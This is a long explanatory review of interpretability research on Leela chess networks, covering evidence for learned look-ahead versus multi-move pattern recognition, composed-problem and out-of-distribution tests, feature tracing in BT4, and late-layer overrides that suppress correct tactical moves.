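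Positions with two different mates in two might have given a cleaner test. Cruz found none among the Lichess puzzles, which exclude them by design because each puzzle has a single winning move. Their absence is therefore not evidence for Cruz's suggestion that such positions may be extremely rare. In some positions that Cruz built by hand, Leela did not always play either mate, even in fairly simple ones. L12H12 also linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other, so the lines were less cleanly separated than in the 609 puzzles.

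### What the result is worth

Jenner and colleagues called their findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead in the June 2024 preprint of their paper and, a little more confidently, "clear evidence" in the final version. They acknowledge that, in both versions, they studied only unusually complex positions and do not have a precise account of how Leela implements look-ahead.

The second limit matters a great deal for understanding how Leela normally plays. Jenner wrote in reply to a comment on his post that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, though the team had not measured this carefully. He added that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game. Look-ahead may therefore explain how Leela solves hard puzzles but not most of its rating.

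He gave Filan a slightly different account. His best guess was that the network always does some look-ahead, because switching a mechanism off completely is probably hard for a neural network. But he thought simpler rules already settle the move in many positions, so removing the look-ahead there would change nothing. Both accounts are guesses, and the experiments could not distinguish an inactive mechanism from one that is active but unnecessary.

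In his post, Jenner is modest about the project's value. He began it convinced that any network this strong must do something like search, and he assumed that finding evidence of search would require understanding the network. But established methods produced evidence of look-ahead fairly easily, and the team learned little about the algorithm behind it. He thought another three months of work could lead to a more meaningful understanding, but he was not sure it would be worth the time.

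He considers the results interesting as science but "only mildly useful for AI safety". He did the work partly to get a real example of learned search that researchers could study, but he had never expected to find in Leela the explicit objective that the usual safety worry involves.

A commenter objected that an explicit objective might not be necessary, because researchers might detect a harmful plan in advance if they could read the future actions that justify a system's present ones. Jenner agreed that he had perhaps overstated the importance of explicit objectives, but he doubted that the method would carry over from chess, where the rules define every possible action and a stronger engine can supply the correct line. Neither is true of most real-world plans. Even for Leela, he said, the results could not have shown whether the network was trying to win or pursuing some other goal that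 usually coincides with winning.

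## Is it look-ahead or recognition of multi-move patterns?

The experiments on Leela show that its choice of move depends on information about squares that matter two or more turns later, but not how the network obtained that information. The commenter who listed exceptions to the knight sacrifice on g6 argued under Jenner's post that Leela may never work through the later moves, and may instead have learned from a great many games which arrangements of pieces make the sacrifice succeed.

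### Same information, different origin

Even a stored pattern for the sacrifice has to include whether the rook can land on h4 and stay there. If an experimenter corrupts the activations on h4, the pattern no longer fits and the network favors the knight move less, as Jenner and colleagues observed. A probe could also read the rook's destination, because it is part of the pattern. The commenter concluded that these methods can't distinguish look-ahead from pattern recognition, even in principle.

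The two accounts predict different behaviour in unfamiliar positions. If no training game contained the bishop's retreat to h6, a pattern-matching network might still detect that the bishop can reach that square, but it would play the knight move anyway, because nothing in its training connected the retreat to the knight move. A network that looks ahead would find the bishop's block. It would also need less training data and could find long combinations, almost all of which are new to any player.

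Jenner replied that there is no sharp line between look-ahead and recognizing multi-move patterns. If training included one rook mate on h4 that a bishop blocked on h6, the network might learn to handle only that case. It might also generalize to a rook on h3, to rook mates anywhere on the board, to mates by a bishop, or even to a rook that traps a queen instead of a king. Each step relies less on specific memories, and the extreme case is a tree search with no chess knowledge. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads carry information about future moves in a wide range of positions.

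The commenter didn't insist on a sharp boundary, but considered even the broad cases to be pattern recognition. A human player can see the knight sacrifice at a glance and play it after checking that its conditions hold. Calculation feels different because the player imagines the moves one at a time and looks at each result. By this standard, the example puzzle is a poor test of look-ahead, since a good player can solve it without calculating.

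*Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* extended the evidence for look-ahead to longer lines, but Cruz acknowledges that its experiments can't determine whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

### A test on composed problems

In September 2024 the commenter tried to distinguish between the explanations by comparing Leela's choice of move with its value output. If Leela picks the first move of a mating combination because it has calculated the mate, its value output should also show an almost certain win. The value could be much lower if Leela picks the move because the move looks promising.

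The test used composed problems, which are invented rather than taken from games. They are often hard to guess and look unlike the positions Leela trained on. The commenter scraped 193,704 of them from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition, then removed problems with invented rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish, which left 54,424. In many of these, White wins easily and the challenge is to win quickly, which Leela never learned to do. The commenter therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

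Leela chose the right first move in just over half of the problems, far more often than by guessing. But its estimated chance of winning was only about 40% on the mates it solved, however long the mate was, and about 30% on the mates it failed. When White had far less material than Black, the average estimate fell to zero, although White was winning and Leela had found the winning move.

A rough calculation suggests that look-ahead explains few of Leela's solutions to these problems. If Leela's estimated chance of winning were 100% whenever it had worked out the mate and 30% otherwise, an average of 40% would mean that it had worked out (40 − 30)/(100 − 30), or one in seven, of the mates it solved. The true share could be lower, because the estimates for solved and unsolved problems had similar distributions, with no sign of a jump in confidence when Leela found the move.

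Leela solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones, while people and search programs find deeper mates harder. The commenter took this as a sign of pattern recognition, but also suggested that short problems tend to have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves to make clever. If so, depth and the strangeness of the first move vary together, and the test doesn't show which one affected Leela's results.

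Longer mates are harder for Leela's networks on puzzles from ordinary games. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested BT4, one of the newer Leela transformers, on mates from Lichess, using a single forward pass per move.

| Mate in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |

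The commenter expected a falling score from a network that looks ahead, but stored patterns could also explain it, as they could the similar decline in Leela-CF's scores.

### Jenner's reply, and what remains in dispute

Jenner thought the composed problems were often too hard for Leela to work out, and that it would then find the first move partly by luck, because the move happened to look natural. His team had tried to exclude such cases by dropping every puzzle that a much weaker network could solve. The commenter had considered using the same filter on the composed problems but decided against it, because critics could then object that the test contained only positions that networks are bad at.

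Another possible explanation for the low estimates is that Leela's value output falls back on counting pieces in strange composed positions, because it learned from games where a player far behind in material nearly always loses. However, Jenner and colleagues found that disturbing the look-ahead mechanism also lowers Leela's estimated chance of winning, so in ordinary puzzles the look-ahead information does reach the value output. The low estimates therefore suggest that Leela had not worked out most of the mates it solved. We can't tell from this test whether it works out the shorter, more natural combinations in Jenner's set.

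Jenner and the commenter disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Jenner found it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and he expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The commenter accepted that the results also fit a mixture, in which Leela relies mostly on patterns and look-ahead occasionally helps. But the commenter thought the results ruled out calculation as a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles, and Jenner thought this conclusion was too strong to draw from one unusual kind of puzzle.

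Jenner and the commenter also disagreed about what learning to search would look like. Some toy networks memorise their training examples and then, after much more training, switch to a general rule, a change called grokking. The commenter expects a similar turning point between patterns and search, where the network no longer needs much of its stored knowledge, and doubts that Leela has reached it. Jenner also thinks Leela is short of any such point, but he doesn't see why one must exist, since a network needs less stored knowledge as soon as it does anything cleverer than looking up whole positions in a table.

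### Keeping positions out of the training data

Nobody in this exchange controlled what Leela had seen in training. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* reports an experiment that did control the training data, on a different network. The researchers trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on the best-move labels from ChessBench, the Stockfish-scored dataset described earlier. Before training, they removed every position that can arise only after a pawn has promoted, such as a position with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. These made up about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions. The network chose each move in one forward pass, and nothing stopped it from making illegal moves.

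The researchers then tested it on positions of the kinds they had removed, and on other unusual boards.

| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Whole puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% | 54.7% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% | – |
| Game positions with extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | – |
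| Game positions with bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | – |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% | 22.7% | – |
| Boards of knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | – |

The network solved almost as many unfamiliar puzzles as familiar ones, with 1,000 puzzles in each set. The gap of about four percentage points is less than twice its standard error (about 2.2 points), so it could be chance. The network evidently doesn't need to have seen the same collection of pieces before. But a second queen moves like the first, and a pattern that needs a queen to cover g8 will work with either. The researchers removed certain combinations of pieces from training, whereas the commenter's argument is about removing a tactic.

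All four illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles involved a pinned piece, but such mistakes were rare, since 342 positions had a pinned piece on the board. A player can respect a pin by imagining the move and noticing the check, or by recognising an attacker, a piece and a king on one line. These results don't show which method the network uses, even for this simple skill.

The lower scores on game positions with extra pieces may not reflect worse play. A puzzle has only one good move, but a player with an extra queen often has many winning moves, and the network may choose a different one from Stockfish.

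The network fails most clearly on the boards of knights and rooks. Each has the two kings, two to four white rooks and three to 15 white knights, with White to move under the normal rules. A board with nine knights and three rooks has very roughly 65 legal moves, so a player who moved at random would match Stockfish's first choice about 1.5% of the time and one of its top ten about 15% of the time. The network did so 2.0% and 13.8% of the time. Some of its moves may still have been winning, since White has so much material, but there is no sign that it could calculate on an unfamiliar board.

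The network also played whole games of Chess960 and of Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. In each tournament, it faced five weakened versions of Stockfish or, for Horde, of a related program.

| Game | Legal moves | Share of points in tournament | Place among six | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.92% | 61% | 3rd | 1550 ± 45 |
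| Chess960 | 99.36% | 36% | 5th | 1571 ± 51 |
| Horde | 95.96% | 15% | 6th | 1178 ± 68 |

In Horde, the network won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but in its results table 76 is the total for both colours.) This poor result is weak evidence about look-ahead because Black has no enemy king to attack, so even a perfect internal search for checkmate would have the wrong goal.

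Chess960 is a fairer test because the goal is unchanged. Although Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side, the network's share of the points fell from 61% in standard chess to 36% in Chess960. Its opponents search the same way in both games. On Lichess its rating hardly changed, and the researchers suggest this is because human players also lose the help of familiar openings and patterns. The Lichess figures are a weak comparison, though, because people made up 57% of its opponents in Chess960 and only 14% in fast standard games.

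The network applies the rules of movement in a very wide range of positions, chooses good moves in positions that resemble its training data, and plays worse as positions become stranger. These results fit both recognition of patterns built from general parts, such as which squares a piece can reach, and shallow look-ahead that judges the final position by familiar patterns. They are strong evidence only against a general search that works equally well on any board.

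Leela may generalise better because it is a far stronger player. Its policy network has a Lichess rating above 2600, according to Jenner's post. But there is no equally clean test of Leela. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) reports tests on boards with randomly placed pieces, but Leela searched for two seconds per position, so the results don't isolate a single forward pass.

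### Tracing the reasons for a move

Lin and colleagues took another approach, following the computation inside a network called BT4 from the board to the move. BT4 has 15 layers with 32 attention heads per layer, and it represents each square with 1,024 numbers. It is larger than the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied, so a similar finding in BT4 would show that look-ahead isn't limited to one network.

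A single number in an activation rarely has a clear meaning, so the researchers trained a substitute for each of the two parts of every layer, the attention heads and the small network that follows them. Each substitute reproduces its part's output using a set of 16,384 features. Only 30 features can be active on a square at once, which makes each one easier to interpret. For example, one feature is active on squares where the opponent has a knight, and another on squares that a player's own bishop can reach.

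The researchers then traced each candidate move in three steps.

1. They removed the contribution of each active feature and recorded how much the probability of the move changed.
2. They kept the features with the largest effects, 200 of them in their main example.
3. They removed each of these in turn and measured the effect on the later ones. Where a later feature changed by more than 10%, they drew a link.

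The linked features form what Lin and colleagues call the reasoning pathway for the move. The substitutes are imperfect copies that capture more than 60% of the variation in every layer's output. The attention substitutes do worst in the middle layers, near where Jenner and colleagues found information about the third move.

In the main example, White can checkmate at once by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for another queen capture. The pathways contained sensible reasons for the mating move. Cutting the information that three features carry from the bishop to h7 lowered the probability of the mate to 23.4%, and a stronger intervention on the same features lowered it to 0.7%. A black knight on g7 blocks the black rook on f7 from guarding h7. Copying the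 feature for the rook's protection onto h7, so that the pawn appeared defended, lowered the probability of the mate to 9.3%.

Surprisingly, White's own pawn on g2 lowered the probability of the mate, although it has nothing to do with the mate. Removing the pawn raised the probability to 91.7%, and removing only the feature that marks it had nearly the same effect. The researchers traced the influence to features for the safety of White's queen and king. With the pawn in place, White's position appears stable, and the network ranks a more cautious move higher.

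This case favours pattern recognition. Queen takes h7 is checkmate whatever stands on g2, so the pawn there should not affect a network that examines the resulting position. BT4 seems to have added up considerations for and against each move, and an irrelevant one changed the result. But Lin and colleagues chose a position in which the network rated three moves similarly, and BT4 solves 99.6% of mates in one.

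Another of their cases looks more like look-ahead. It is a mate in two with the same key moves as Jenner and colleagues' puzzle, a knight sacrifice on g6 and then a rook move to h4. The pathway for the knight move includes features representing the h7 pawn's guard of g6 and a cluster of rook-attack features on h4. A feature in the last layer then carries information from h4 back to g6. This resembles the route Jenner and colleagues found in the smaller network, but also includes the pawn that will capture the knight.

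The commenter's objection still applies, because a stored pattern would also need a rook that can attack from h4. Stronger evidence of look-ahead would be a feature that treats the h-file as already open. In the current position, the pawn on h7 stands between h4 and the king. It leaves the file only when it captures the knight, so a rook on h4 attacks the king only in the position two moves later. If the rook features on h4 take the pawn's departure into account, the network represents at least that much of the future board, but the pathway doesn't show whether they do.

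### Do parallel pathways amount to search?

One of the other commenters on Jenner's post argued that a network able to follow one line should have enough capacity to follow several at once, and asked whether anyone could find moves that a network considers in parallel. Lin and colleagues provide a partial answer. For many positions, they took the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two favourite moves, V₁ and V₂, and measured their overlap:

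O = |V₁ ∩ V₂| / |V₁ ∪ V₂|.

An overlap of 7% means that the two sets of 100 share about 13 features.

| Positions | Mean overlap | Shared features, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 of 100 |
| Network confident (probabilities at least 0.8 apart) | 1.63% | 3 of 100 |
| Network torn (probabilities at most 0.2 apart) | 8.39% | 15 of 100 |
| Both moves start on the same square | 13.7% | 24 of 100 |
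| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | 0 of 100 |

The pathways also have little influence on each other. In positions where the network was confident, with the two moves' probabilities at least 0.8 apart, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but those in the other move's pathway by only 1.8%. The 1.8% figure deserves some caution, since the second move has a probability of at most 10% in these positions. The researchers prefer to trace moves above 25% because the effects on unlikely moves are noisy.

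BT4 therefore seems to assess its candidate moves side by side, mostly with different features. A search within one forward pass would probably have to work this way, since the network has too few layers to consider one move after another. But a network that only recognises patterns would produce separate pathways too. Leela scores each move from the activations on its starting and target squares, so two moves on different squares depend on different features. Moves that share a starting square overlap more, which fits this explanation.

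Learned search also requires the network to compare lines of play, but these measurements cover only first moves. A pathway could depend only on the current position and still be separate from the other pathways. The pathways also influence each other only weakly, which gives no sign of a step where the network weighs one move's consequences against another's. Any comparison may happen only at the end, when the scores become probabilities, and Cruz's results for two competing lines are also consistent with this. Parallel pathways remove one reason to doubt that a network could search, but they are roughly what we would expect from either look-ahead or pattern recognition.

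### Experiments that could separate the accounts

The commenter suggested fine-tuning Leela (training it a little further) on help-mates, problems in which both sides cooperate to checkmate one of the kings. Patterns from ordinary play mislead here because the opponent no longer defends. A procedure for stepping through moves would still be useful once the network had learned to expect different replies, so Leela should learn help-mates quickly if it has one. The commenter expected the result to be hard to interpret. Jenner predicted that Leela would learn faster than an untrained network, but mostly because of what it knows about pieces and mating positions, so fast learning would not be clear evidence of look-ahead.

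So the speed of learning can't settle whether the network is looking ahead or recognizing patterns. A better experiment would fine-tune the network only on help-mates in two, then test it on help-mates in three. A procedure the network can repeat should carry over to the extra move, at least within the range of its look-ahead, while patterns learned from the shorter problems should help much less.

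The commenter also proposed a thought experiment in which a network learns to predict both the best move and whether the position is a forced mate, but one tactical motif is removed from the mate labels only. The network still learns to play the combination. The commenter expected it to fail to predict the mate, and argued that if it succeeded, it must have followed its own moves to the end. Jenner expected it to succeed for a narrow motif, but was less sure about a broad one such as all mates on the back row. He reasoned that the two outputs share most of the network, so what one learns may help the other. Success would therefore not prove look-ahead.

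Removing a tactic from all of the training data would avoid this problem. This is practical, since the 270-million-parameter network was trained on four graphics processors, using data filtered from hundreds of millions of positions. Researchers could remove every position in which a bishop drops back to block a mate, and every position in which the threat of such a block decides the best move, while keeping other blocks and other bishop retreats. They would then give the network a position in which a sacrifice fails only because of the defence they had excluded. Repeating this with wider and wider exclusions, along the lines of Jenner's examples, would measure how far the mechanism generalises, which is what he and the commenter disagree about.

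Cruz suggests testing Leela on chess with slightly different rules. A strict version would change how one piece moves, fine-tune the network only on positions where the change matters immediately, and test it on positions where the change matters on the 3rd move. A network that works through the line should apply the new rule there without further training, whereas one that relies on stored combinations would still follow the old rule. But the second kind of network could also pass if its patterns share a feature for where the piece can go, because fine-tuning would update that feature everywhere. Researchers could check for this by blocking the feature on the 3rd move's target square and seeing whether the network reverts to the old rule.

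## When the network finds the right move, does it play it?

Whether Leela looks ahead or recognises multi-move patterns, its information about later moves affects play only if it still influences the output of the last layer. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, so their data include no cases where Leela has this information but plays a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such cases by reading a move from every layer. They found thousands of puzzles in which the right move ranks first partway through the network but not at the end. The revised paper, now titled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, argues that look-ahead works normally in these puzzles but that a preference for safe moves in the later layers overrides it.

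### Reading a move from every layer

After the last layer, Leela has a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and its policy output converts these lists into move probabilities. The logit lens, a technique from research on language models, applies the same conversion to the lists from an earlier layer. This is equivalent to running the network with the contributions of all later layers set to zero.

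In most modern language models this is easy, because each layer simply adds its results to the residual stream. Leela also rescales the stream after every addition. An attention step, for example, computes

h_new = LayerNorm(α · h + attention(h)),

where α is a constant of about 2.34 and LayerNorm brings each square's list to a standard mean and spread before multiplying it by learned scales. If an experimenter skipped the later layers entirely, the policy output would receive numbers on a scale it never met in training. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the later attention and feed-forward results to zero but kept the later rescaling. They dropped the constants that the later rescaling steps add, and found that keeping them changed the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

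Other researchers train a small translator for each layer to reproduce the network's final output. That would not work here, because the translator learns to remove any disagreement between a middle layer and the last one, and that disagreement is what the study is about.

The network is T82, which Ruoss and colleagues rated at 2292 without search. Sandmann and colleagues confirm that it is the network Jenner and colleagues studied, but put its size at about 95 million parameters instead of 109 million. They mostly used the original version, which reads the last eight positions of a game, so they downloaded the game each puzzle came from.

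They then held a tournament in which each layer's readout was a separate player and always chose its most probable move. Each pair played 400 games. The ratings have margins of 9 to 25 points.

| Move read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

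Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, barely changes until about layer 10, and then climbs steeply. The last three layers account for 1,151 of the 1,917 points gained between input and output, and the last layer alone for 598. When the researchers ran the same players as bots on Lichess, against only other bots, the blitz ratings followed a similar pattern, with 946 after layer 11, 1482 after layer 13 and 2099 for the full network.

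The middle layers probably contribute more than these ratings suggest. The policy output was trained to read layer 14, so a middle layer may hold a lot of useful information that the lens can't decode. The first version of the paper proposed that the middle layers build features that the last layers use to choose a move, and noted that the sharp rise starts at layer 12. That layer contains L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the 3rd move's target square back to the 1st move's. L12H12 may therefore contribute to the rise, but the layer also contains 23 other heads and a feed-forward network, and the tournament doesn't measure their effects separately.

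The ranking of moves also changes late. On 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early layers' ranking of the legal moves correlates negatively with the final ranking, and the correlation stays low until about layer 12. In the GPT-2 language models, the corresponding correlation rises almost linearly from the first layer to the last.

### Forgotten puzzles

Changes to the preferred move in late layers are often corrections. One of the paper's examples uses the same idea as the knight sacrifice on g6, with the colours reversed. Black gives up a knight on g3, a pawn captures it, and a rook mates on h6. The knight move first leads at layer 6, with 27%. A queen check that loses the queen overtakes it at layers 9 and 10, and a quieter rook move leads at layer 12 with 52%. The last layer gives the knight move 88%.

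Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten when an earlier layer ranks the correct move first but the final output doesn't. In their main example, Black can force mate by capturing on f1 with the queen. All the other legal moves lose, including the two queen retreats that the full network rates highest.

| Move read after | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
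| Layer 10 | 59.3% | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

The full network solves 88.6% of the 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used. The figures that Sandmann and colleagues report for a later experiment imply that about 450 of the puzzles it misses, or roughly two in five, are forgotten ones. They also found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they tried, including smaller ones with 10 layers.

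They filtered the same Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues did, but now the weak network, Little Demon 2, had to give the first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply a probability above 70%. The full network had to get the first move wrong after some earlier layer had ranked it first. It also had to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% when it reached them, so it can finish the combination once the first move is played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The same filters gave 23,601 puzzles that the full network solves.

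After layer 13, just before the last layer, the network has the right first move in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles and 76.7% of the solved ones. The last layer therefore changes a right first move to a wrong one in about 3,800 puzzles and a wrong one to the right one in about 5,500, so it helps more often than it hurts, even on difficult tactics. In the remaining 56% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move had already lost first place before the last layer, so earlier layers also contribute to the override.

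"Forgotten" also covers cases where an early layer ranked the right move first for a poor reason. After layer 0 in the example above, four queen captures share 98% of the probability. That layer has evidently learned to rank captures highly, and one of these happens to be mate. The rise to 88% by layer 12 looks more like calculation, but both count under the definition.

### Look-ahead in puzzles the network gets wrong

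To find out whether the right move in these puzzles comes from look-ahead, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three experiments of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten set. They had to change one rule for making corrupted positions, which required the correct move's probability to drop below 10%. In a forgotten puzzle it may already be below 10%, so they required the move's log-odds to fall by at least 1 instead.

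Patching the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves again had a far larger effect than patching other squares. To judge individual puzzles, the researchers patched a random square for comparison and set a threshold that only 5% of those random patches exceeded. The effect of patching the 3rd move's target square exceeded this threshold in 85.9% of 5,597 forgotten puzzles.

Attention head L12H12 also works as usual in forgotten puzzles. Setting its one weight between the 3rd and 1st moves' target squares to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of these puzzles. In 61.6% of them, this lowered the log-odds more than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Two of the other heads that *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* had linked to later moves, L12H17 and L13H3, showed a similar pattern.

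In the forgotten puzzles, the network chooses a wrong 1st move, so the researchers gave the probe the correct one. Probes then predicted the 3rd move's target square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Part of this gap may come from harder positions, since probes on a random network also do worse on the forgotten puzzles.

These results show that information about the 3rd move is present and affects the score of the 1st, but not that this information made the right move rank first at layer 13. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and layer 13 ranked the right move first. They cut weights in the network and read the move again after layer 13.

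| What they cut | Right move loses first place |
|---|---|
| The L12H12 weight between the 3rd and 1st moves' target squares | 29.9% |
| All of L12H12's other weights | 9.8% |
| L12H12's largest other weight | 5.8% |
| The corresponding weights in L12H12 and L13H3 together | 44.4% |

The control rates are not zero because the right move often has only a narrow lead at this layer, with a median probability of 39%. The researchers call the rates lower bounds because information about the 3rd move can travel by other routes. But in more than half of these puzzles the right move keeps its lead after both cuts, and in some it may never have depended on look-ahead. The conclusion that the network "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it" is well supported for a substantial minority of forgotten puzzles and plausible for the rest.

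Leela's value output complicates the claim. The commenter who tested Leela on composed problems argued that if the network had worked out the win, this output might be expected to show it. In forgotten puzzles, its mean estimates are a 21.6% chance of winning, 42.1% of drawing and 36.3% of losing. In solved puzzles, the chance of winning is 63.0%. After the right move is played, the estimated chance of winning in forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%, and in 97.0% of them the value output rates the resulting position above the one reached by the network's preferred move.

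Sandmann and colleagues explain the low estimate with an identity from reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation. The value of a position s under a given way of playing is the average value of the positions it leads to, weighted by how often the player chooses each move:

V(s) = Σ π(m) · V(s after m).

When π is the network's own move probabilities, the right-hand side gives a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the value output's 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the right move, which has an average probability of 16.9% and, by the network's estimate, wins 75.7% of the time. So the move probabilities and the value output are consistent, and the value output describes how the game would go if the network played it without search.

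That explains the number well, but if the value output had detected the win, it should be well above 21.6%. It learned from games in which an outside search chose the moves, and such a search nearly always finds these solutions. Either the override affects both outputs, or the network connects the right squares in these positions without determining that the line wins.

### A late preference for safe moves

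In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3%, the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues took this as a sign that the last layers favour safety, and they devised a measure of what each layer favours.

The measure uses the hand-written scoring terms of Stockfish 8, the same source from which McGrath and colleagues took concepts for their AlphaZero probes. For a concept c, such as the safety of the player's own king, and a layer ℓ, it is

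Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) · [c(position after m) − c(position now)],

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the layer's readout gives to move m. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 centipawns and 30% to one that worsens it by 10, its preference is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 centipawns. Unlike a probe, this measure shows whether the moves a layer favours tend to improve the concept.

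Averaged over 10,000 positions from games between programs, the early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11 onward, the preference shifts towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Taken alone, this shift could simply reflect better chess, because strong programs defend carefully and the late layers play much better than the early ones.

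The researchers therefore changed the preference directly. For each concept and layer, they calculated the direction in the activations that most increases the full network's preference for the concept, averaged it over ordinary game positions, and added a multiple of it to the list on every square:

h′ = h + α · (average length of h) · v.

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength and sign (this α is unrelated to the constant in the rescaling step). They tried strengths from 0.25 to 1.5 with both signs. To avoid overstating the method's performance, they chose the best strength on a random half of the 10,000 puzzles, measured the solve rate on the other half, and repeated this 200 times.

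Weakening the network's response to the opponent's threats after layer 13 had the largest effect, raising the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. Fifty random directions, tested in the same way, did far worse. With α fixed at −0.5, the network solved 519 puzzles it had missed and failed 129 it had solved. This setting recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set and 71.7% in the separate filtered set, which was not used to choose it.

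The change is large, since the added vector is half as long as a typical activation vector. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than recover moves that an earlier layer had ranked first. A network that takes more risks will do better on puzzles even if no earlier layer had found the solution, because every puzzle contains a winning move and that move is usually aggressive.

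Sandmann and colleagues tested one version of this objection, that steering merely makes the network favor captures, checks or sacrifices. Across the 31 concepts, steering worked somewhat better for those more closely tied to particular kinds of move, with rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.45 depending on the measure of success. But the directions for the opponent's threats, the player's own threats and the opponent's exposed king did clearly better than that relationship predicts. The fourth safety concept, the player's own king safety, did only slightly better than predicted and helped only in the last layers.

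Steering at an early layer gives better evidence that something late in the network suppresses the right move. Raising the preference for attacking the opponent's king after layer 2 brought the solve rate to 92.1%, though the network then failed 186 puzzles it had solved before. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this recovered, the right move's probability through the middle layers was almost the same as without steering. About three quarters of the gain in its log-odds appeared in the final layer, which now lowered them in only 32% of these puzzles. So the early change mostly weakened the final layer's suppression of the move and did little to strengthen the move in earlier layers.

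Lin and colleagues found something similar in BT4, where a pawn irrelevant to a mate in one made a cautious alternative more likely. Such caution may well help in ordinary games. Training on puzzle solutions made Leela-CF weaker in games, and only games between the steered and original networks would show whether steering also weakens play.

### What training would have asked for

Leela was trained to copy the distribution of moves that a search explores, not to solve puzzles. If the search favored the quiet move in these positions, the network would be copying it correctly, and the fault would lie in the training objective. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, using the settings of the original training run.

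The search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. The network is trained to match these visit shares, so if these positions had come up in training, the loss would have pushed it towards the correct move.

The search finds correct moves that the policy output misses because, in the self-play settings, the search tries every legal move at least once, and the value output usually rates the position after the correct move as winning. The median search stopped after 861 visits.

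The researchers also compared layers by the policy part of the training loss, which is smaller when the network's probabilities are closer to the target. On forgotten puzzles, the last layer raises the average loss from 1.72 after layer 13 to 2.22 in the final output, and the readout after layer 13 is closer to the target in 77.5% of these puzzles. On solved puzzles, the last layer lowers the average loss from 1.03 to 0.52.

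In a narrow sense, this means the training objective is not at fault, because the target for each of these positions is correct. But training minimises the average loss over positions that occur in self-play, and the forgotten puzzles most likely never occurred there. A preference for safety that lowers the loss on nearly all self-play positions will survive training even if it fails on rare ones. The network fails because it extends such habits to unfamiliar positions, and the choice of training positions contributes to that.

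In a full engine, the override adds some search time but has little other effect. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela at different search budgets, with either its normal policy output or the policy read after layer 13. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the engine played the right first move.

| Positions searched | Forgotten, final policy | Forgotten, layer 13 policy | Solved, layer 13 policy |
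|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

### How far the result reaches

Jenner and colleagues identified L12H12 as a component used for look-ahead, but nobody has identified the components that implement the preference for safety behind the override. The one clue is that the feed-forward network's output grows sharply in the final layer, which fits the idea that this step reshapes the ranking of moves.

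The evidence for "safety" also depends on handwritten concepts from Stockfish 8. These concepts score the board after one move, so even a sound sacrifice looks reckless. The network's own features may represent safety differently. Forgotten puzzles appear in several Leela networks, but the patching, ablation and steering results come only from T82.

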